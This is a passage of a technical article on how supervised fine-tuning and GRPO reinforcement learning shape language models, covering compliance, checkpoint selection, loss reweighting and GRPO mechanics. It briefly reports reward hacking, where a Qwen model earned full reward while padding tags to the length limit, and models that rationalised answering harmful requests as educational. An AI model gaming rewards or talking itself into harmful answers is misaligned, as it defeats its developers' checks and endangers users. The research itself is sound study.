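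The trained models usually left out the banned ingredients even when asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional dish. They had learned to avoid certain words rather than to follow a rule about their own recipes. That would be acceptable in an app that must never mention the five ingredients, but not in one that must also answer questions about ordinary recipes.

GRPO did more of this damage than SFT, although Agarwal had expected it to do less. His explanation is that the SFT examples were complete recipes, so they kept training the model on the other parts of a recipe. The GRPO reward depended only on whether five ingredients were absent.

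He then rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked about a chef. In both comparable runs, whenever one behaviour improved, the other got worse. The model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere, with compliance near 3%. This was one simple reward in a small training run, so the result doesn't show that RL can't teach the distinction.

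The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. The untrained model had never been taught a ban, so its scores probably reflect how readily it names common ingredients when asked. The model trained with the context-dependent reward scored highest on listing the ingredients it avoids, yet it used them in nearly every dish.

Adding 20 examples that stated the ban outright did not help the SFT model list the ingredients. It still named only 0.16 of the five on average, and compliance fell to 78%, though Agarwal ran this test only once. He also tried to predict from the model's internal activations which ingredients it would omit. He reports there that the model avoided garlic only 19% of the time, which can't be true of a model that leaves all five ingredients out of nine dishes in ten, so it's unclear how this analysis relates to the other results.

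The study covers only one model, five ingredients and one prompt wording per test, but it shows how much a single compliance rate can miss.

### Longer training and longer reasoning

Some experiments may make SFT look superficial because they stop training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several base models on about 20,000 maths problems. Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, generated the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. Each solution included long exploratory reasoning before the final explanation.

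After one pass over the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much better at maths but had gained little in coding and science, and it followed instructions less well. Earlier studies had found the same pattern and concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes. Several scores outside maths fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than before fine-tuning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the model finished at 68.9%, up from 64.2% before fine-tuning.

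The model's answers became much longer early in training and then shortened again, and scores tended to be lowest when the answers were longest. A developer who saved a checkpoint while scores were low would have underestimated what SFT could do. Token accuracy normally rises as SFT continues, so it probably would not have revealed the drop in scores.

For the same number of weight updates, repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. After 640 updates at the same batch size, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% on AIME24, a maths competition, when trained on 2,500 examples eight times, compared with 48.0% when trained on 20,000 examples once.

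The researchers also changed the kind of solution. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with LiveCodeBench as the coding test.

| Training examples | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.8% | 39.7% | 29.1% | 54.8% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 90.1% | 48.5% | 31.0% | 56.6% |
| The same maths, final explanations only | 77.4% | 45.1% | 31.8% | 63.7% |
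| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 72.5% | 37.2% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| A number game with long reasoning | 87.6% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 52.3% |

In the number game, Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It contains very little maths, yet training on it raised the MATH-500 score by almost 11 points. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general habits from the long reasoning, such as checking a result or going back after a dead end. The layout of a finished answer can't explain much of the gain, because training on the final explanations alone raised MATH-500 by less than a point.

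Yang and colleagues found something similar. In both studies, the structure of the worked solutions mattered more than the particular problems. The two groups differ mostly in what they call this, with Yang and colleagues treating structure as format imitation and Ren and colleagues treating it as a skill that can transfer. The Countdown results support the second description, at least for this model, because the learned procedure helped with problems quite unlike the training examples.

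The 8-billion-parameter model, however, followed instructions best after training on short explanations, and training on Countdown left it slightly worse at this than the base model. The human solutions lowered its IFEval score by 17 points, so a developer who trained on them might wrongly blame SFT itself for the drop.

Smaller models benefited less from the long reasoning. Gains were modest at 4 billion parameters, and at 1.7 billion, performance barely improved or got worse on every test. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still wrote long answers, which the researchers interpret as copying the appearance of reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, training on ten much shorter solutions nearly doubled the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model and the 1.7-billion-parameter one had different pretraining, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a very small model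 may do better with short examples in a style close to its own.

Training on long reasoning also made the three tested models, which had 8 to 20 billion parameters, more likely to answer harmful requests. This reduces compliance where a specification requires refusal. After this training, 67.3% of the 14-billion-parameter model's responses to harmful requests contained signs of reasoning that justified answering, for example by calling the request educational. The share was 31.0% after training on final explanations alone and 6.3% before training. These figures come from a fixed set of rules for classifying responses, which may have misclassified some.

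Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the 14-billion-parameter model, using the same problems and the same number of weight updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general abilities were mixed. They say this doesn't establish that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT also had the advantage of checked solutions from a larger model, whereas GRPO trained on the model's own attempts.

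### How far SFT and GRPO move a model

SFT and GRPO may also differ in how much they change the original model. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo-2 7B Instruct with each method on the same school-level maths questions and saved 20 checkpoints per run. The solutions used for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1.

They measured the change in two ways. KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. The researchers averaged it over the tokens of reference solutions from MATH-500. For the weights, they subtracted each original matrix from its trained version and calculated the Frobenius norm of the difference:

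$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which they then normalised.

The KL divergence rose faster under SFT than under GRPO and levelled off much higher. The weights also changed far more under SFT. With both methods, the largest changes were in the query and key matrices, which control how strongly the model attends to each earlier token.

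The learning rates make these differences hard to interpret. Rajani and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for GRPO, because each method worked best at its own rate. They tried GRPO at ten times its usual rate, but the accuracy reward collapsed after about 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update made training somewhat more stable but worsened every benchmark score. The experiment therefore shows how far each method moved the model under settings that worked, not at equal rates.

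GRPO improved MATH-500 scores modestly, and SFT improved them slightly more. SFT also caused bigger losses than GRPO on most tests of general knowledge. Rajani and colleagues suspected that SFT had overwritten facts stored in the middle layers. When they froze some of the weights in those layers during SFT, the GPQA-Diamond score rose above the original model's but other scores fell, so the cause remains uncertain.

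GRPO isn't always gentler than SFT. In the recipe study, it removed more of the model's knowledge about ordinary cooking. In an early GRPO run by Rajani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the required tags and then began adding more of them after its answer until it reached the length limit. One such response got the full reward because the answer was correct and the required format was present, even though the failure to stop could break a program reading the output.

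How much training changes a model's output probabilities is a poor guide to whether the model complies. Suppose that in the email example the model gives the closing brace 51% and the comma 49%. If training swaps the two probabilities, the KL divergence at that token is only 0.0008, but under greedy decoding the model now writes the comma and can go on to the missing field. If training instead lowers a correct token from 90% to 55% and raises the only alternative from 10% to 45%, the divergence is 0.29, but the model still writes the same token.

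### Token accuracy in these experiments

None of these six studies uses token accuracy as a performance measure. Rajani and colleagues came closest by plotting the SFT training loss and running their checkpoints over reference solutions to calculate KL divergence. The experiments therefore show how SFT changed the answers models write on their own, but not whether token accuracy would have tracked those changes.

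## Prediction studies: do scores before reinforcement learning forecast results after it?

Developers who run RL after SFT usually start from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on test problems, assuming it will also lead to the best model after RL. Kang and colleagues tested this assumption in mathematics, using over a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models. Each of their RL runs took up to five days on eight GPUs, so few developers could try RL from every checkpoint.

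Accuracy here means task accuracy, the share of freely generated answers that are correct, not token accuracy. It is a compliance rate for a specification whose only requirement is a correct answer. A checkpoint can score well on it and still be a poor starting point for RL.

### Changing the training regime or the data

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on maths solutions written by two larger reasoning models, then trained it with GRPO on problems from the MATH collection. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used a different set of solutions and a different set of RL problems. The final score was average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to competition questions, with 64 answers to each problem.

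In one design, the researchers took all the examples from the same source and varied the number of examples, the number of epochs (passes over the data) and the learning rate. In the other, they trained every model for one epoch and varied the data, choosing the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

Mistral's accuracy after SFT kept rising for four epochs on the same examples, but its accuracy after RL improved only through the second. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy well above the base model's, yet its accuracy after RL fell as SFT continued.

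For the same amount of SFT computation, two epochs on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. The problems came from repeating the examples many more times than that.

Training on short solutions had a similar effect to training for extra epochs. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random sample, but scored lower after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns less from them about hard problems. Short solutions aren't necessarily harmful in a mixture, though, since Qwen3-4B's best final result came from combining 10,000 of the longest solutions with 10,000 of the shortest.

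### Held-out loss and pass@64 as predictors

In one Llama3-8B setting, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variance in final accuracy under a linear fit ($R^2 = 0.43$).

The researchers tried two other predictors, pass@64 and held-out loss, which is the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. They compared the predictors by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well a predicted ranking of $n$ models matches the real one:

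$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank. $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If a forecast for five checkpoints swaps two adjacent ranks and is otherwise correct, $\rho$ is 0.9.

| Rank correlation with the final result | Task accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, training regime varies | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
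| Mistral-NeMo-12B, training regime varies | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, data vary | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, data vary | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss has no score in the last two rows because each dataset had its own held-out examples.

The case for pass@64 is that GRPO can learn from a problem only if the model sometimes solves it, and a high pass@64 means that the model can solve many of the problems at least occasionally. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in pretraining checkpoints that went through RL without SFT in between. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. Measuring pass@64 takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate so many answers.

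They suggest using the predictors together. A developer can first discard checkpoints with both low accuracy and high held-out loss, then rank the others by pass@64. To forecast the final score, the developer runs RL from a few checkpoints and fits a line to the results.

These forecasts were less certain than the rankings. For Mistral under varying regimes, $R^2$ on models left out of the fit averaged 0.29 for task accuracy, 0.57 for pass@64 and 0.79 for held-out loss, and all three changed a lot depending on which models were left out. For Llama3-8B, the averages were 0.57, 0.87 and 0.88. The paper describes these as fits on half the models, but the Llama3 figures match the appendix's results for fitting on five of 16. An even split gives a slightly higher $R^2$ for task accuracy, 0.64.

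### Why a token-level measure can work

Held-out loss is a token-level measure, based on the same teacher-forced probabilities as token accuracy. In this study, it predicted the result of RL better than the accuracy of finished answers did, so token-level measures can help predict that result.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, across 36 models, pass@k after SFT closely followed loss on held-out pretraining text. The fit was better at larger values of $k$.

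Token accuracy may not predict as well, because it doesn't measure how large each probability is. In the email example, the comma counts as one miss whether the model gives it a 45% probability or, after many more epochs, 1%.

If the model samples 16 answers during RL, as in Kang and colleagues' GRPO runs, the earlier checkpoint will almost certainly write the comma in at least one of them. The later checkpoint has only a 15% chance of doing so, and RL can't make the comma more likely without a good answer to reward. This kind of overconfidence is a plausible reason why held-out loss predicted the results so well. Kang and colleagues did not report token accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how much worse it would have predicted them.

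### How far the study can be trusted

The correlations come from few models. The experiments that varied the regime used 16 versions of Llama3-8B and 10 of Mistral, and those that varied the data used 17 and 12. The data rows in the table are also averages over three groups with different SFT budgets. The 12 Mistral models therefore average four per group, and a random guess would rank four models perfectly one time in 24.

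Each final score is the best of several RL runs, so the predictors forecast a set-up's best result, which may differ from the result of a single run.

The study covers only mathematics and GRPO. Mistral-NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, is larger than the models usually called small. The researchers did not test their predictors on Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three models, because its final scores were too close together in most comparisons. They treated it as a qualitative example instead. It was also the model on which accuracy after SFT was most misleading.

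### A shared validation set

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a way to compare datasets by measuring every model's loss on the same 199 held-out solutions. All their training sets consisted of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so none differed much in style from the validation set.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest validation loss reached during SFT had a correlation of −0.92 with the accuracy ceiling after RL, so datasets that produced a lower loss tended to lead to better final models. The researchers estimated this ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy during RL and extrapolating to the level where the curve flattened out. For Llama3.2-3B, they instead used the best accuracy reached within 200 RL steps, and the correlation was −0.96.

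RL changed the Llama model very little. With the smallest dataset, its accuracy rose from 24.2% after SFT to 25.0% after RL, and with the largest from 67.7% to 70.4%. When RL adds so little, accuracy after SFT is bound to be a good forecast too, so the Llama result doesn't show that loss is a better predictor than task accuracy.

Ding and colleagues also used validation loss to decide when to stop SFT. For most datasets, the best time to switch to RL was when the loss was within 2% of its minimum. On their largest dataset, switching much earlier lowered the estimated ceiling from 84.0 to 80.7 points. On a smaller set of easy problems, the best time came slightly later, after the loss had begun to rise. Continuing SFT until the loss was more than 10% above its minimum caused a sharp decline.

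This agrees with Kang and colleagues about the danger of overtraining, but it also shows that stopping too soon hurts results. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints of one SFT run. Generalisation after RL also improved at first as the SFT loss fell, then levelled off, so fitting the examples very closely did no harm in that experiment.

### When pass@64 barely changes

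Programming is a harder test of pass@64. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems. They saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 epochs and ran the same GRPO training from each. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 problems.

| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@10 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL, retested |
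|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best accuracy before RL was the worst one to start RL from. Pass@64 would not have helped much to predict this, because it was between 89.7% and 93.2% for all five checkpoints. Pass@10 was misleading, since its ranking of the checkpoints before RL has a correlation of −0.7 with the ranking in the last column.

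The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between the shallowest and deepest checkpoints was more than 32 points in the peak scores, which came from 20 answers per problem during training, but about four points in a retest with 128 answers per problem. Every checkpoint also had a lower pass@10 in the retest than before RL. The deepest checkpoint ranked last in both evaluations, although its retest score was higher than its supposed peak.

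Aphale and Liu blame a loss of variety. In their set-up, GRPO compares eight answers to the same problem and learns nothing if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

At 18.7% accuracy, about 19% of groups are useless. In the run the paper describes in detail, the deepest checkpoint fell to 2% accuracy during RL, and at that level 85% of groups are useless. The 19% figure is probably too low, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard, and a model with 18.7% average accuracy may have no chance on many of them.

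They propose checking entropy before RL. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and they measured it at the first token of the answer, which requires no generation. Higher entropy correlated with better results (0.69). It was less convincing as a rule for choosing a checkpoint, because their threshold marked the 1.9-epoch checkpoint as risky, but that checkpoint did best in the retest.

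Raising entropy artificially didn't help either. Retraining the deepest checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to leave some probability for every other token in the vocabulary, raised accuracy before RL to 60.0%, the highest in the study. But pass@10 during RL never exceeded 21.4%. This was a single run, though it is the most extreme case here of a good score before RL followed by a bad result.

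The reversal did not occur in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It started at 35% to 41% accuracy, so most groups contained both right and wrong answers. After RL, all four checkpoints were within about four points of each other on pass@10 and ranked in the same order as before. The choice of checkpoint may therefore matter most for a weak model on a hard task.

### Nearly perfect on the training examples

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, took overtraining much further, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on maths for 32 epochs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 15.8%, up from 15.2% after two epochs, but the gap between pass@k and pass@1 shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2, and RL then improved the model less. Choosing the model with the higher pass@k would have given the better starting point for RL, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

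The 32-epoch model had a training loss of 0.002. If that is the usual average per token, its token accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.7%, because the model misses a token only when it gives the correct one a probability of 50% or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69 on that token. The model was a worse starting point for RL despite this near-perfect accuracy. The paper doesn't report token accuracy on new examples, which could have been much lower.

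The researchers also tried to repair the overtrained model by averaging its weights with the original model's, then resetting the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. RL worked better afterward, so a developer who has trained for too long may not need to start again, although keeping an earlier checkpoint is simpler.

### PEAR: changing the loss to prepare for RL

Choosing a checkpoint can only help if one of the available checkpoints is a good start for RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, changed the SFT loss instead. They first compared existing loss variants on logic puzzles, using 19 models in total. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the variant that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a fairly high probability was the best before RL but the worst after identical RL training.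 Rankings by pass@k at large $k$ did not reliably hold after RL either, which is another reason to be cautious about using pass@k to compare models trained with different losses.

Their explanation is that SFT examples usually come from another model and may continue in ways that the model being trained would almost never generate. During RL, the model learns from its own answers, which rarely include those continuations, so training on them helps little.

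Their method, PEAR (Policy Evaluation-inspired Algorithm for Offline Learning Loss Reweighting), gives less weight to tokens that lead into such continuations. It multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{p_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability from the model being trained and $p_\beta$ the probability from the model that wrote the example. The constant $\gamma$ was 0.999. The product covers only the tokens *after* $t$, so a token's weight depends on whether the model would plausibly continue as the example does.

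A product of many ratios can become extremely large or small, so Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio. Each later token can lower a token's weight by at most about 8% or raise it by at most 35%. If the next ten tokens are all much less likely under the trained model than under the writer, a token keeps about 45% of its normal weight. With 50 such tokens, it keeps about 2%.

Researchers fine-tuned four Qwen3 base models on one collection of puzzles, trained them with GRPO on a second, and tested them on new puzzles from the second collection.

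| Accuracy after RL | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without SFT | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | 8.4% | 13.1% | 49.5% | 53.3% |
| PEAR, then GRPO | 13.1% | 38.3% | 59.8% | 61.7% |

Ordinary SFT was far better than no SFT in this test, but in Kang and colleagues' maths experiments it often made Qwen3-4B worse after RL. This may be because the base models could already solve many of the maths problems but few of the puzzles, and so had much more to learn from SFT on the puzzles.

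PEAR raised average maths accuracy after RL by four to six points for three of the four models tested, and from 14% to 39% for the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a greater mismatch between that model and the one that wrote the examples. Ordinary SFT may also have damaged skills that the model already had.

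The weighting had to account for later tokens. A simpler version that weighted each token only by its own probability ratio did worse than ordinary SFT on maths for three of four Qwen3 models. PEAR needs token probabilities from the model that wrote the training data. Developers can't always get these from a commercial model, but using a different open model's probabilities worked nearly as well.

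PEAR did not always have higher task accuracy than ordinary SFT before RL. A developer who chose between the two checkpoints by that score could have discarded the one that RL would have improved more.

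## What reinforcement learning trains that supervised fine-tuning does not

GRPO trains the model on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, and gives a single reward for each whole answer. Unlike SFT, it never shows the model a reference answer.

### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sets out the procedure. For a prompt $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, $z_1$ to $z_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

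$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the email model writes eight answers and two comply. With a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each compliant answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each of the other six has an advantage of −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

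Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|z_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups, and $|z_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ in answer $i$, divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good answer raises the objective only until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. For a token in a bad answer, lowering the probability raises the objective only until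 the ratio falls to 0.8.

The last term penalises drift from a reference model. Despite the name, this model has no connection with the reference answers. It is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The penalty for each token is

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_\theta} - 1$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the frozen model and the current model give the token. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used $\beta = 0.04$ and 64 answers per question.

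GRPO can find a decisive token without anyone marking it. Say all eight email answers are identical up to the order number, after which two continue with a comma and six close the brace. On the shared tokens, the upward push from the two good answers cancels the downward push from the six bad ones. Only at the next token do the pushes differ, and there the comma becomes more likely and the brace less likely. (The cancellation is exact only for answers of equal length, because the objective divides each answer's contribution by its length.)

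Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a compact formula for this. Leaving out clipping, the drift penalty and the division by length, they show that if $k$ of $G$ answers succeed, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction to move the weights to make the successful answers more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failures. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.43 for two successes in eight and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four.

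Accidental differences between compliant and noncompliant answers also affect training. If both compliant answers happen to begin the polite note with "Thanks", that opening becomes more likely too, although it had nothing to do with the reward. These effects should mostly average out over many groups. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare success gets an especially large weight, whether or not it was luck. A single success in a group of eight has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65.

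### When a group teaches nothing

The all-right and all-wrong groups in Aphale and Liu's experiment were useless because GRPO sets every advantage to zero when the rewards in a group have zero standard deviation. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the drift penalty then remains. If each of the $G$ answers in a group independently complies with probability $p$, the expected share of groups with mixed results is $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$.

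| Chance that one answer complies | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

A model that has high token accuracy but complies only once in a hundred attempts gives GRPO a training signal on about one prompt in 13. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't help if the model never complies.

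GRPO samples its answers, so the relevant chance of compliance is the one under sampling. On the first example email, the model never complies under greedy decoding, but if it finishes correctly whenever it samples the comma, 99% of groups of eight contain both compliant and noncompliant answers. A developer who tests only greedy compliance could wrongly conclude that RL would have no compliant answers to reinforce.

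Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using the share of 64 attempts in which Llama-3.1-8B had solved each one. On average, 44% of problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. They say 11.2% would give no signal at any group size because the model had solved them every time or never. That figure is too high, because a problem with a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt has about an even chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts.

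DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all answers pass or all fail, and samples others in their place. This avoids wasted updates but can't produce a correct answer to a prompt the model always fails. Partial credit can help, because a reward for each correct JSON field separates bad answers from worse ones even when no answer complies, although the model may then learn to get only the easy fields right. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so prompts the model nearly always or almost never gets right have less relative weight than in GRPO.

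A mixed group isn't always useful either. On the path-star puzzle with five arms, a model that guesses the first node succeeds 20% of the time, so 83% of its groups of eight would be mixed. But the rewarded answers would be lucky guesses, so RL would have no method to reinforce.

### The parity task

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a task where a model learns a reliable method, doesn't use it under greedy decoding, and starts using it after a little RL. The prompt is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, known as the parity. Some training answers are long and give the running product after each number, while the rest are short and give only the final product.

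The long answers are easy to learn because each step is one multiplication. A short answer gives the product of 50 numbers directly, which is extremely hard to learn from examples, so the model can only guess and is right half the time. It still writes both kinds in the proportions it saw in training. If a share $p$ of the training answers are long, its sampled answers are right with probability $p + (1-p)/2$, or 62.5% for $p = 0.25$.

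Greedy decoding does worse. Every long answer starts with the first number in the list, and so do half of the short ones by coincidence, so the model writes that number first. It must then either continue or stop. Given this beginning, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

For $p = 0.25$, continuing has a probability of 40% and stopping has a probability of 60%. The model takes the more likely option, so it stops, and its answer is right half the time. Once $p$ exceeds one third, continuing is more likely, and the model gets every answer right.

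RL can push the model past this threshold. STaR, the simplest of the three RL methods in the paper, samples answers, keeps the correct ones and applies the SFT loss to them. This filter keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so each round raises the share of long answers from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. Reaching 40% takes one round if the share starts at 25% and four if it starts at 5%.

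Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model made of linear predictors, trained with STaR and a reward that checks every step. In this model, greedy decoding fails when less than one third of the training answers are long, but succeeds after RL. The number of RL rounds needed grows only logarithmically as long answers become rarer, and training stays efficient unless long answers are exponentially rare in $d$.

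The evidence for transformers and GRPO is experimental. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found almost the same threshold. When the task used 50 numbers and 25% of the answers were long, GRPO raised greedy accuracy from about 50% to 100%, but it could fail if it began too early in the first stage of training. When only 5% of the answers were long, RL was unreliable after 20,000 steps of next-token training and more likely to succeed after 50,000.

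They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems, with worked reasoning in only 5% of the examples. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on reasoning in every example, as the theory suggests. The model then kept improving, and its answers began to differ from the training examples. The researchers think it was drawing on its pretraining by then, which their theory leaves out.

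### What should happen to token accuracy

A compliance reward in RL has no term for matching the reference answer, so it does not reward the model for keeping the wording it learned in SFT. Total token accuracy can therefore fall while compliance rises, as in the invented email results.

The parity task is a small example. Tsilivis and colleagues don't report token accuracy, but it can be calculated for an idealised model with 50 numbers and 25% long answers. Before RL, token accuracy is 95.6% and greedy answers are right half the time. After RL, token accuracy is 94.7% and greedy answers are always right. RL changes the model's top choice at only one point, which is whether to continue after the first number. Continuing matches all the long reference answers but misses half of the short ones, and that half outnumbers the long answers.

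The drift penalty is the only part of the objective that resists such changes, and it does so indirectly, because training computes it on the model's own answers. It is also weak. If training has halved a token's probability relative to the SFT checkpoint, the penalty pushes it back up with a weight of $\beta(p_{\text{ref}}/p_\theta - 1)$, which is 0.04 with the *DeepSeekMath* setting, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a good answer in the email group. But for wording that doesn't affect the reward, the advantages tend to average out, so even a weak pull may be enough to prevent such changes. Tsilivis and colleagues left the penalty out of their GRPO runs, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration.

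Any fall in token accuracy after RL may still be small, since token accuracy can't change by more than the share of reference tokens at which the model's top-ranked token changes. *SRFT* (2025) reports that RL mostly alters uncertain predictions and leaves confident ones unchanged. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO and found that their top-ranked tokens differed at about 4% of positions in generated text. If the same held on reference answers, token accuracy could change by at most about four percentage points.

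Drifting further from the reference model doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on school maths, and the most accurate one had drifted relatively little.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test with two 3-billion-parameter models. It reports perplexity on the reference answers, which is lower when a model gives those answers more probability. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems. The three RL and SFT versions all started from the same model.

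| Training | Correct answers, greedy | Perplexity of reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 13.1 |
| SFT on final answers | 11.5% | 2.1 |
| RL, reward for a correct answer | 38.3% | 34.9 |
| RL, reward for the reference answer's log-probability | 37.9% | 1.8 |

In one of four combinations of model and dataset, RL with the ordinary reward more than doubled the success rate while the reference answers became much less likely on average. Perplexity did not get clearly worse in the other three. But in all four, RL resulted in far higher perplexity than SFT and about three times the success rate.

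Perplexity can get worse without token accuracy falling. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that a reward for correct answers barely changes when the chance of the right answer drops from 1% to 0%, whereas perplexity rises sharply. The model becomes confidently wrong on some problems but gets more problems right overall, so its token accuracy on these short answers may well have risen. The last row shows that a reward that includes the reference answers can preserve their probability.

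### The argument over new abilities

Because GRPO depends on successes that the model already produces, many researchers conclude that RL makes existing abilities reliable and adds no new ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that RL-trained models beat their base models when given a few attempts per problem, but that the base models often caught up when given many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* calls this pattern "sharpening" and uses "expansion" for cases where RL also raises pass@k at large $k$.

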